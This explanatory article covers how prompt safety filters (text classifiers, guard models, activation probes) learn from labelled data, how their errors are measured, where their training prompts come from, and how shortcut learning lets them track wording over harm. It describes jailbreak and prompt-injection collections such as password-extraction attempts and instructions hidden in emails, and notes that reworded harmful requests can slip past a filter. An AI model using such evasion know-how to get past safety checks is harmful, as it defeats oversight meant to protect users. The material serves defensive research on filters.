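# How Training Data Shapes What a Prompt Safety Filter Detects, and What Inserted or Erased Text Does to It

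## What is a safety filter, and how does it learn from labelled prompts?

A safety filter is a model that reads a prompt (whatever a user sends to an AI system) or the system's response, and labels it safe or harmful. It runs alongside a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and only does this labelling. Engineers also call it a guardrail or a moderation classifier.

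Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, consider this training too fragile to rely on alone. Their employer, Google DeepMind, now runs a separate filter for requests that would help with cyberattacks. Developers can also update a separate filter without changing the chatbot, an advantage that the team at Astroware AI stresses in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on its filter.

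### Before the model, after it, or both

An input filter checks the prompt before the language model processes it, so blocking a prompt also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. An output filter checks the answer and can catch harmful results from innocent-looking requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives the example of an image or video generator that produces something inappropriate from a benign prompt. Products may use either filter or both.

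*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) replaced separate filters with a single one that first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. It includes the prompt because some answers look harmless without it. The paper also arranges filters in stages by how much compute they use. In one version, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a heavier one. The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in live traffic.

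The developer decides what happens after a verdict and may block the request, log it, send it to a different model or pass it to a person.

### Three designs

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into numbers. All three common designs begin with this step.

The smallest kind of filter is an ordinary text classifier. A developer takes a small language model already trained on general English text and trains it further on labelled prompts, which is called fine-tuning. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built theirs on DeBERTa, a family of such models, in sizes of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Meta's PromptGuard 2, which *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes, uses the same family at 86 and 22 million. Unlike most filters, it looks only for explicit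 jailbreaking techniques, which are phrasings that override a chatbot's safety training.

A guard model is a safety filter made by fine-tuning a large language model. Later guard models followed the design of *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. Its input has four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, a list of forbidden categories with a description of each, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". Each of those words is a single token, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. Meta trained the model on three quarters of the 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by its in-house red team, whose job is to attack the company's own models.

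The third design, the probe, is a small classifier trained on the activations of the language model it guards, which are the intermediate numbers that model already computes for each token. The probe has no language model of its own. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens of the prompt to get a list of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in such a list.

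Probes are popular because they cost almost nothing to run. Checking every request with a second language model of similar strength could double the cost, whereas the best probes that Kramár and colleagues built performed nearly as well as a Gemini model with a classification prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) is larger, a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters. On BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, it had an F1 score (defined below) of 82.7, compared with 84.4 for WildGuard, a guard model with seven billion parameters. The probe's parameter count makes it look slightly more efficient than it is, because it also needs the underlying eight-billion-parameter model to work. Only someone with access to that model's internals can install such a probe.

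### From labels to a score

The linear probe is the easiest case to follow, because every step fits on a line.

Each training example is a pair. One half is the list of numbers *x* that stands for the prompt. The other is the label *y*, which is 1 if the annotator called the prompt harmful and 0 if the annotator called it safe. The probe has one weight for each number in the list, together written *w*, and an offset *b*. It multiplies, adds up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

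z = w · x + b

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result *s* is the score. A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, large positive totals give scores close to 1, and large negative totals give scores close to 0. At the start of training the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are too.

A loss function then measures how badly the scores disagree with the labels. The usual choice, which Kramár and colleagues also make, is cross-entropy:

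loss = −[ y · ln(s) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − s) ]

For a prompt labelled harmful, only the first term of the loss remains. The loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5, and 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses. For a prompt labelled safe, the pattern is reversed, and a score of 0.9 gives the loss of 2.30.

Training lowers the average loss in small steps, using calculus to find the direction of each step. Each example changes weight *i* in proportion to (y − s) · xᵢ. If the label y is 1 and the score s is too low, every weight with a positive xᵢ on that prompt goes up a little, and if the label is 0 and the score is too high, those weights go down. Over many examples, a weight grows when xᵢ tends to be higher on the prompts labelled harmful than on the rest, regardless of what xᵢ measures. Kramár and colleagues repeat the adjustment 1,000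 times over the whole training set.

Text classifiers and guard models learn in the same way, except that training can also change the layers that produce *x*, so the network can build new features as well as weigh old ones. In a guard model, the "label" is the correct next word, and the loss falls as the probability of that word rises.

### The threshold and the decision boundary

To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to pick a threshold above which the filter calls a prompt harmful. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, which separates what the filter calls safe from what it calls harmful. For a linear probe with a threshold of 0.5, the boundary is the flat surface where w · x + b equals zero. An edit that shifts the activations parallel to this surface leaves the score unchanged, even if it changes the text a great deal, while a shift perpendicular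 to it changes the score and can flip the verdict. The boundary of a fine-tuned language model has no such simple shape, but the verdict still depends on which side of it an input falls.

The choice of threshold depends on whether false alarms or misses are worse. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the smallest weighted total of both errors on a separate set of prompts, with false alarms on everyday traffic weighted most heavily. In some of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filter would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The Bangla filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt that scores 0.43 or higher. It sends a lower-scoring prompt to review if no label has a probability above 0.55. It also has a second threshold, 0.35, for anyone who wants to catch more and can accept the extra refusals.

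A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of harm only if about 80% of the prompts with such scores carry the harmful label, and training does not guarantee this. In the comparison in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard and another guard model, Qwen3Guard, were among the best at separating safe from unsafe text but ranked worse on measures of how closely their probabilities matched the labels.

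Thresholds also transfer poorly from one benchmark to another. Tsatsos set the probe's threshold so that it caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a collection of 450 hand-written prompts in which safe and unsafe questions share the same alarming words. At that threshold, the probe caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, depending on the model.

### Where harm enters the calculation

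The loss formula contains only a score and a label. The concept of harm enters training only through the label, which a person or another model assigned by applying some policy. If the labels marked prompts with an even number of words, the same algorithm would optimize the filter to match those labels instead.

OpenAI has run classifiers of this kind for years. According to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

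Llama Guard's input includes the list of forbidden categories, but a model can be given such a list and not use it. If every violent prompt in the training data were labelled "unsafe", the model could predict those labels without the list, so ignoring it would not raise the loss. Inan and colleagues therefore took harmful examples, deleted the violated category from the list, and changed the label to "safe". With these examples in the training data, ignoring the list raised the loss.

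The gpt-oss-safeguard models reason step by step from a policy that the developer supplies at the time of use. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better. The reasoning may also take too much time and computing power for a filter that checks every message.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester runs a filter on 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts, with these results:

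| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful prompts | 80 | 20 |
| 100 safe prompts | 10 | 90 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe prompts that it wrongly flags, here 10%. Some authors use the complements of these rates instead. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that the filter misses, here 20%, and specificity is the share of safe prompts that it lets through, here 90%.

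Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful. The filter flagged 90 prompts, and 80 of them were harmful, so its precision is 89%. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, so it would drop if they were rare.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

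That comes to 84% here. Papers quote F1 more than any other measure, but it can hide large changes in the error rates. If the tester lowers the threshold so that the filter flags 92 of the harmful prompts and 30 of the safe ones, F1 only falls to 83%, but three times as many harmless users are refused. F1 is therefore more useful alongside the error rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports both, giving its smaller model an average F1 of 90.9, a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%.

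The last measure, AUC (area under the curve), needs no threshold. Pairing each harmful prompt with each safe one makes 10,000 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction in which the harmful prompt has the higher score. If that happens in 9,000 pairs, the AUC is 0.9. Random scoring gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC means that a good threshold exists for that set of prompts, but the filter may not be using it.

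These numbers mean little unless the test's labels match what the filter is meant to detect. Islam and Surdeanu report an F1 of 8.5 for the larger PromptGuard 2 on AEGIS2.0, a general set of safe and unsafe prompts, and count this in favour of their own method. Much of the gap between the two probably comes from the choice of test, because PromptGuard 2 is meant to detect jailbreaking techniques, and a plainly worded harmful request contains none.

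### What the score tracks

Islam and Surdeanu also largely isolated the effect of training data by training one 86-million-parameter classifier three times with the same settings, each time on a different dataset. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 reached an F1 of 87 on that dataset's own test prompts and 57 on those of ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages to a chatbot. The version trained on ToxicChat reached 77 on its own test prompts and 73 on those of AEGIS2.0. The version trained on WildGuardMix reached 87 on its own test prompts and 58 on those of ToxicChat. Some of the spread reflects different labelling policies, and some datasets are harder than others. Still, the three filters learned to flag different things despite having the same architecture and loss.

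It is hard to tell from F1 what each had learned to detect. Tsatsos provides better evidence by testing probes on three kinds of prompt at the default threshold of 0.5. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts from OR-Bench and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the borderline safe prompts, which share topic or vocabulary with harmful ones. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation and some may be wrong, but so many false positives suggest that the probes respond partly to how dangerous a request sounds. A near-perfect AUC does not rule out reliance on cues other than harm. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, argues that classifiers with an AUC above 0.99 may owe part of it to recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

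A high score therefore means that a text resembles, in some respect, the prompts labelled harmful in training. Any filter's score may track what the request is for, or only some other property that correlated with the label in the training data.

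## Where do the safe and harmful prompts come from?

A developer needs thousands of safe prompts and thousands of harmful ones to train a safety filter. Safe prompts are easy to find, but harmful ones are a small minority of what people type into chatbots, and outside researchers rarely see the logs of the most popular services. These researchers therefore write harmful prompts themselves, collect other people's attacks on chatbots, search public logs, or generate prompts with a language model. They usually get the safe prompts from different sources.

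The developer then deletes near-copies, labels the prompts, pools the source datasets and sets part of the data aside for testing. In some pools, the developer labels prompts by their source, such as marking everything in a list of harmful requests as harmful and everything in an archive of office email as safe, without anyone judging each prompt individually.

### Harmful prompts from researchers and attackers

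*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. The researchers wrote 50 of them and had an uncensored language model generate the rest, showing it five of the 50 in each round and asking for ten more. The requests are mostly short commands, and the list reads as though a person wrote it.

This method produced a lot of repetition. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced its own benchmark, used manual and automatic comparison to count 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, or about nine wordings per behaviour. *Intent Laundering* (2026) compared the requests pair by pair and found that over 45% were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, against nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of maths problems. There is no agreed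 threshold for calling two prompts duplicates, so the 11% means little without the GSM8K comparison.

Repetition in training data can be useful, since nine really different wordings of one request could teach a filter to ignore the wording. AdvBench offers little such variety. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that many of its prompts differed only superficially. Another said that most of the sentences in BeaverTails seemed to rework the same harmful action. That is one person's impression, but the duplicate counts support the complaint about AdvBench. Researchers still use AdvBench heavily, for instance in work on erased text that uses its 520 requests alongside 520 safe prompts.

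Red-teaming prompts are a different kind of harmful prompt, because their writers are trying to get past a chatbot's defences. Anthropic has published a dataset of such attempts, and Do-Anything-Now (DAN) collects jailbreak prompts that circulated among users. Other collections come from games and contests. Mosscap contains about 224,000 attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, across eight difficulty levels, and Microsoft's LLMail challenge collected malicious instructions hidden in emails. Every participant is attacking, so these collections contain no safe prompts. Entries within each collection also share a format. In the version Fomin used, every Mosscap entry follows the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), and every LLMail entry has a subject line and a body.

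### Harmful prompts from real users

User logs record what people ask a chatbot when nobody has told them to attack it. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled users' first messages to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, sent between 30 March and 12 April 2023. The dataset has 10,166 messages, of which 7.1% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak attempts. The researchers split it at random into equal halves for training and testing, so the training half has roughly 360 toxic messages.

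ToxicChat used an existing toxicity detector, Perspective, to help label its messages, because reading thousands of harmless messages to find a few toxic ones is slow. Of the first 7,599 messages, 4,668 scored so low on Perspective that the researchers accepted them as non-toxic and read only the other 2,931. A trial had suggested that this method would miss about one toxic message in 48. It saved about 60% of the labelling effort, but it also means that some of ToxicChat's non-toxic labels depend on Perspective's scores.

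ToxicChat seems to have been worth the effort. Lin and colleagues trained the same small text classifier on six older toxicity datasets, one at a time and all together, and tested each version on ToxicChat. Training on the best single dataset gave an F1 of 51.6 and training on the combination gave 42.7, while training on ToxicChat's own training half gave 72.1. The classifier trained on the combination caught 5.1% of jailbreak attempts, and the one trained on ToxicChat caught 83.5%. ToxicChat's training and test messages came from the same demo and the same two weeks, so some of this lead may be due to that similarity. But chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions, whereas people on social media tend to post their views, so a classifier trained only on posts is unlikely to recognise a harmful instruction.

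### Harmful prompts from language models

A model can generate harmful prompts on any topic and in any quantity. Models generated most of WildGuardMix, the dataset built for the WildGuard guard model. Rao, Han and colleagues chose 13 kinds of harm, listed narrow topics within each by hand, and had GPT-4 write requests on those topics (*WildGuard*, 2024). They then removed requests that shared too many three-word sequences with others. Some developers skip the topic lists and have a model generate examples from a written policy.

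The team also had a model rewrite its plain prompts, both safe and harmful, as adversarial ones, using jailbreak tactics found in real user logs. Without the safe rewrites, a filter could have flagged every prompt that used a jailbreak tactic without making a mistake.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) report in *Aegis2.0* that 85% of WildGuardMix's training data came from GPT-4. They also found little in the data about suicide and self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. They had reason to look for gaps because they were presenting a competing dataset, but both subjects matter to anyone running a public chatbot.

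### Safe prompts

The easiest way to get safe prompts is to reuse text collected for another purpose. Fomin used Dolly 15k and OpenOrca, two sets of instructions for training chatbots, along with emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Such text differs from AdvBench in many ways besides being harmless. An office email may not ask for anything, and it is usually much longer than AdvBench's one-line commands.

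WildGuardMix takes 6,000 safe prompts, written by people talking to a chatbot, from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations for teaching chatbots to be helpful and harmless. These prompts do little to train a filter on safe questions that sound dangerous, so Rao and colleagues also had GPT-4 generate borderline safe prompts. Some follow the ten types of safe question in XSTest, which include words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events. A standard example is asking how to kill a Python process, meaning a running computer program. Other generated prompts raise a sensitive topic in a harmless way.

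XSTest itself is small, with 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and is only meant for testing.

### What goes into a large mixture

The WildGuardMix training set has 86,759 rows. A prompt that appears with both a refusal and a compliant answer takes up two rows. The counts below come from Rao and colleagues' totals for each source and kind of harm, and add up to 20 rows fewer than the full training set.

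| Part of WildGuardMix (training) | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, model-generated | 22,575 | 11,849 |
| Adversarial, model-generated | 20,547 | 20,389 |
| User logs | 944 | 944 |
| Human-written datasets | 2,130 | 7,361 |

Overall, 53% of the rows have a harmful prompt, and the adversarial part and the user logs are each balanced. But among the plain model-generated prompts, harmful ones outnumber safe ones by almost two to one, and more than three quarters of the prompts from human-written datasets are safe. A filter could therefore predict the label to some extent from whether a person or GPT-4 wrote the prompt.

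Aegis 2.0, from NVIDIA, has 34,248 samples, about half of them prompts alone and half prompts with answers. Ghosh and colleagues wanted harmful prompts from real interactions rather than synthetic ones, and took prompts from HH-RLHF, DAN, Do-Not-Answer and AI-Assisted Red-Teaming. However, AI-Assisted Red-Teaming is a method for generating attacks with a language model, so some of the prompts are synthetic.

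Mistral-7B, an early model that often complied with harmful requests, wrote most of the answers in Aegis 2.0. It refused so rarely that the team used another model, Gemma-2-27B, to write 5,200 refusals. Feng, Zang and colleagues note in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) that datasets for output filters often have a similar split, with safe answers coming from models with safety training and harmful ones from models without it.

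### Specialist prompts

General datasets contain few requests whose harm only an expert would notice. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a question about hiding one may be a request for help with fraud. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExpGuardMix, a dataset that covers finance, medicine and law. It contains 58,928 prompts, of which 31,174 are harmful and 27,754 are safe.

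The dataset began with about 766,000 Wikipedia page titles. Automatic filters removed people, places, companies and terms with no obvious harmful use, and three annotators voted on what was left, which came to 2,646 technical terms. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts around each term, using the term's Wikipedia summary as background, and safe prompts from Wikipedia articles in the same fields. Because the same model wrote both kinds of prompt with the same vocabulary, a filter has less chance of separating them by topic or style than it would if the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the safe ones from emails. Some of the harmful labels are debatable, including one on a question about arbitrage betting, which the paper concedes is not always illegal.

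These specialist prompts make up only 22,182 of the total. The rest come from user logs and from two datasets mentioned above, Aegis 2.0 and HH-RLHF. Choi and colleagues started with 30,007 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and 42,537 from HH-RLHF. Removing near-duplicates left 21,734 and 6,427 of them, respectively. Aegis 2.0 contains prompts from HH-RLHF, which may explain part of the loss. WildGuardMix also draws on HH-RLHF, so the three datasets are not fully independent.

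Choi and colleagues also retrained their filter with one part of the data missing at a time, and found that each part mainly helped with test prompts of its own kind. Without the specialist prompts, the filter's F1 on their own specialist test fell from 93.3 to 85.3, while its average on public benchmarks fell only from 85.7 to 85.1. Without the human-written datasets, the public average fell to 81.3, while the specialist score was almost unchanged at 93.4.

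### Eight collections compared

The sizes below are for complete datasets, except that WildGuardMix's is for its training part and Enron's is for Fomin's sample.

| Collection | Size | Share harmful | Origin | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 100% | Language model, from 50 examples by researchers | Short commands |
| Mosscap | about 224,000 | 100% | Attempts to extract a password | Attacks on a chatbot with a fixed system prompt |
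| ToxicChat | 10,166 | 7.1% | Users of a public chatbot | First messages, mostly everyday requests |
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | Researchers, by hand | Questions that share alarming words |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 | 53% | Mostly GPT-4, plus user logs and older datasets | Plain and adversarial requests |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 | Mixed | Four older datasets | Prompts with and without answers |
| ExpGuardMix | 58,928 | 53% | GPT-4o, user logs and older datasets | Technical questions and general requests |
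| Enron emails | 10,000 | 0% | Company archive | Office correspondence |

The share of harmful prompts in these collections is a poor guide to how often harmful prompts occur in practice. Only ToxicChat is meant to match the proportion in real traffic, and only for one demo over two weeks. Dataset builders choose a share near 50% because a filter needs enough safe and harmful examples.

### Sources with only one kind of prompt

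AdvBench, Mosscap and the Enron emails each contain only harmful or only safe text, as is common among public sources. Fomin pooled 18 datasets and merged two that were very similar. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious, five were entirely benign, and six were mixed. One mixed dataset, a set of attacks embedded in emails, code and tables, was 95% malicious, and another was 91%.

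Overall, 47% of the pool's roughly 105,000 prompts are malicious, but for most prompts, knowing the source dataset is enough to guess the label. By Fomin's counts, about 61% of the prompts come from datasets with only one class. Nearly three quarters of the benign prompts come from datasets with no malicious prompts, and about 80% of the malicious prompts come from datasets that are at least 90% malicious.

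Fomin also checked for exact duplicates between datasets and found a rate of 10.5%. All the duplicates were benign prompts, such as stock instructions and email headers, that appeared in two or more of the benign-only sources.

His pool covers attacks on AI agents as well as harmful requests, so a pool for an ordinary prompt filter might be less lopsided. Every part of ExpGuardMix contains both safe and harmful prompts. Harmful prompts make up 54% of the specialist prompts, 57% of those from human-written datasets and 35% of those from user logs. They are still spread unevenly across kinds of harm. Fraud and deception account for 76% of the harmful finance prompts, and sexual content for 66% of the harmful prompts from user logs.

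## Why might a filter learn something other than harm?

A filter trained on AdvBench's short commands and the Enron emails could score very well on similar data just by recognising commands. It would then flag harmless commands and pass a harmful request written as an email.

A filter can learn a shortcut, which is a rule based on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a prompt harmful. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sets out the general theory, mostly with examples from image recognition. Some rules a network can learn work only on the training examples, but a shortcut also works on new examples collected in the same way. Most tests use only such examples, so a shortcut passes them but fails on data from other sources, where the intended rule still works.

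In one toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Shape, size and position could each be used to classify the training images, so nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended rule.

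Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. A safety filter can similarly judge a prompt by the dataset it came from. This would work especially well in Fomin's pool, because most of its datasets contain only one kind of prompt.

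### One word, counted

Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, and the word "write" occurs in 600 of the harmful ones and 100 of the safe ones. A very simple classifier can treat each word as evidence and add it up in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a prompt is harmful. The two piles are equal, so the total starts at zero. Seeing "write" adds

ln(0.6 / 0.1) = ln 6 = 1.79

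and not seeing it adds

ln(0.4 / 0.9) = −0.81

Absence counts as evidence too, because 90% of the safe prompts lack the word and only 40% of the harmful ones do.

Now the developer adds 500 safe prompts that contain "write", such as requests for cover letters and birthday poems. The word then occurs in 600 of 1,500 safe prompts, or 40%, so it adds only ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 to the total. The extra safe prompts also lower the starting total from zero to ln(1,000 / 1,500) = −0.41. The scores below come from putting these totals into the earlier formula for *s*.

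| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with "write" | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Safe prompts with "write" | 100 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,500 |
| Log-odds added if present | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| Log-odds added if absent | −0.81 | −0.41 |
| Score if present | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Score if absent | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Every harmful prompt with "write" in it now scores lower, even though the prompts haven't changed. The filter may now miss any that it had caught mainly because of that word. Fixing a false alarm can therefore reduce recall, unless the filter has also learned a better way to recognize harm.

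A real filter combines thousands of overlapping features, so the weight it gives one word also depends on the other features. But that weight still depends on both the harmful and the harmless prompts in the training data.

### Why training settles for a shortcut

During training, each example changes a weight in proportion to y − s, the gap between label and score. A harmful prompt that starts with a score of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5. Once a shortcut raises its score to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and the prompt has almost no further influence on what the filter learns. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the usual result, in which the model fits most examples through the shortcut, gets little training signal to learn the intended features, and then overfits the few examples where the shortcut fails. The standard training procedure also favours simple functions, according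 to Geirhos and colleagues, and spotting a word is simpler than working out what a request is for.

Still, a model doesn't always learn a strong shortcut in place of the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small networks to tell whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even, with a shortcut available in whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples, 77% of the two-layer networks learned the true rule, but none did when it was right for only half. One-layer networks got stuck on the shortcut when it usually gave the right answer. A result from an arithmetic task is not enough reason to unbalance a prompt dataset, but it shows that a correlation in the training data doesn't by itself determine what a model will learn.

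### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a strict view. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label, because context can always change what the word contributes. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader would not decide on that word alone, since the review might be sarcastic or say "not amazing". They define a competency problem as a task in which, given any single feature, each label is equally likely. With two labels,

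p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *i*

and everything that decides the label lies in how the features combine. By this standard, half of the prompts that contain "write" should be harmful, and so should half of those that contain "poison".

The definition leads to a simple test. Take the *n* prompts that contain a word, let p̂ be the share of them that are harmful, and calculate how far p̂ is from one half compared with what chance would produce:

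z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

For "write" in the original 2,000 prompts, n is 700 and p̂ is 600/700, or 0.857, so z is about 19. When testing a single word, a z above 2 or 3 is unusual. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and corrected for testing so many, which raised the threshold to about 5.

Their data came from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A very large number of words failed the test, including "for", "to" and "near". The researchers then gave a trained model single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. On RTE, a similar but much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers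 acknowledge, so this is only a rough measure of how the models treat whole sentences.

The test also assumes equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts. After the developer adds the 500 safe prompts, exactly half of the prompts with "write" are harmful, so z is zero. But only 40% of all the prompts are harmful, so the word still raises the odds that a prompt is harmful. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the definition can cover unequal numbers if it requires the word and the label to be independent. Replacing 0.5 with 0.4 in the test gives a z of about 7, and the developer would need 1,250 extra safe prompts instead of 500 to bring it to zero.

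### Words that are real evidence

One objection is that some words are evidence of harm. The name of a nerve agent is a better reason for suspicion than the word "write", so a rule that treats the two alike seems to leave out useful evidence.

Eisenstein gives the example sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. But changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't change the label, while changing "amazing" can reverse it. He also uses a toy grammar to show that single words are uninformative about the label only when several proportions balance exactly. In almost any real dataset, therefore, many words will be informative, and relying partly on most of them is harmless.

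Gardner and colleagues partly concede this. They say that relying on the word "amazing" is fine if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately, but becomes a problem if the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. A safety filter falls between the two. Its developer wants accurate verdicts, but on traffic that differs from the training data and includes prompts worded to avoid detection.

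*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates the two kinds of word by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example would lose its label if the word were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example without the label would give it the label. "Write" is low on both, because replacing it with "draft" leaves a harmful request harmful, and adding it to a harmless request doesn't make that request harmful. The nerve agent's name is often necessary, because the same request about a cheese would be harmless, but it is not sufficient, because history students also use it in harmless requests. A good filter therefore has to use such a word together with its context.

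A high z therefore only makes a word a candidate, and someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the word is irrelevant or real evidence. If it is irrelevant, a tester can replace it and see whether the verdict stays the same. If it is real evidence, replacing it may rightly change the verdict, so the tester needs safe and harmful prompts that all contain the word, to see whether the filter can tell them apart.

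The second check is harder to interpret because the safe and harmful prompts must differ in some other way. Joshi and colleagues used two sets of examples to test how much one model relied on word overlap between sentences. On the examples designed to expose this shortcut, the model was 56% accurate in one set and 94% accurate in the other. The harder set also required grammatical knowledge that was rare in the training data, so reliance on overlap explained only part of the model's errors.

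Even a clearly irrelevant word may do no damage, because the model may not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to edit suspect features out of sentence pairs while preserving the meaning, then measured how much a classifier's predictions changed. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten features and RoBERTa on six, with both classifiers trained on the same data. For sentiment, it found correlated features but no reliance on any of them.

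### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more prompts sounds like the natural remedy. Gardner and colleagues explain why it fails with a simple model of biased collection. Imagine someone who draws prompts from an unbiased supply, in which "write" is equally common on both sides. Each time a safe prompt contains the word, the collector throws it back with probability *r* and draws again. Among the prompts with "write" that remain, the expected share of harmful ones is

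p = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is one half when r = 0 and 86% when r = 5/6, as in the worked example. It does not depend on the number of prompts. With ten times as many prompts from the same process, "write" would appear in 6,000 of 10,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 of 10,000 safe ones, and its presence would still add ln 6. Only z would change, from 19 to 60, because the evidence for the bias would be stronger.

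Gardner and colleagues offer this model only as an approximation of the outcome, and nobody collects prompts exactly this way. For toxicity data, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) suggests three more ordinary causes: who writes online, labellers' biases, and how items are chosen for labelling. All three persist as the dataset grows.

More data removes coincidences. If a word occurs in four prompts and all four are harmful, that may be luck, and if so, another thousand prompts will probably show it. But more data also makes small, consistent biases easier to detect. With a threshold of 5, a word that occurs in 100 prompts fails the test only if at least 75% of them carry the same label, while for a word in 10,000 prompts, 52.5% is enough. Under the model in *Competency Problems*, the expected deviation from the paper's ideal stays the same as the dataset grows and only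 becomes easier to detect, although the paper describes larger datasets as deviating further.

Adding more writers can help if their habits differ, because one person's bias may cancel another's. It does little to remove habits they all share, such as phrases picked up from the same instructions. Tens of thousands of prompts generated by a single language model are probably closer in variety to the work of one writer than to the work of thousands.

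### When small edits remove the correlation

A developer can also edit the existing prompts and label the new versions. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this produces edited examples in which a word no longer predicts the label. The condition is

r · (1 − e) · (1 − 2s) = 0

Here *r* is the bias in the original data. Among edited examples that contain the word, *e* is the probability that the edit put it there, and *s* is the probability that the edit changed the label. The product is zero if any of its factors is zero. The first factor is zero only if the original data had no bias. Making the second zero would require adding every word to every text that lacks it, which makes no sense for language. In practice, that leaves the third, which is zero when *s* = 1/2, so the edits should change the label about half the time.

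Whether editing prompts removes the bias associated with "write" depends on how many labels change. Suppose an editor rewrites all 700 prompts that contain the word, of which 600 are harmful and 100 are safe, and always keeps the word. If no labels change, the edited prompts have the same counts as the originals. If every label changes, 100 are harmful and 600 are safe, so the bias is reversed. If half the labels in each group change, 350 are harmful and 350 are safe. Paired counterfactuals are attractive because the developer keeps every original and adds an edited version with the opposite label, which gives 700 harmful and 700 safe prompts.

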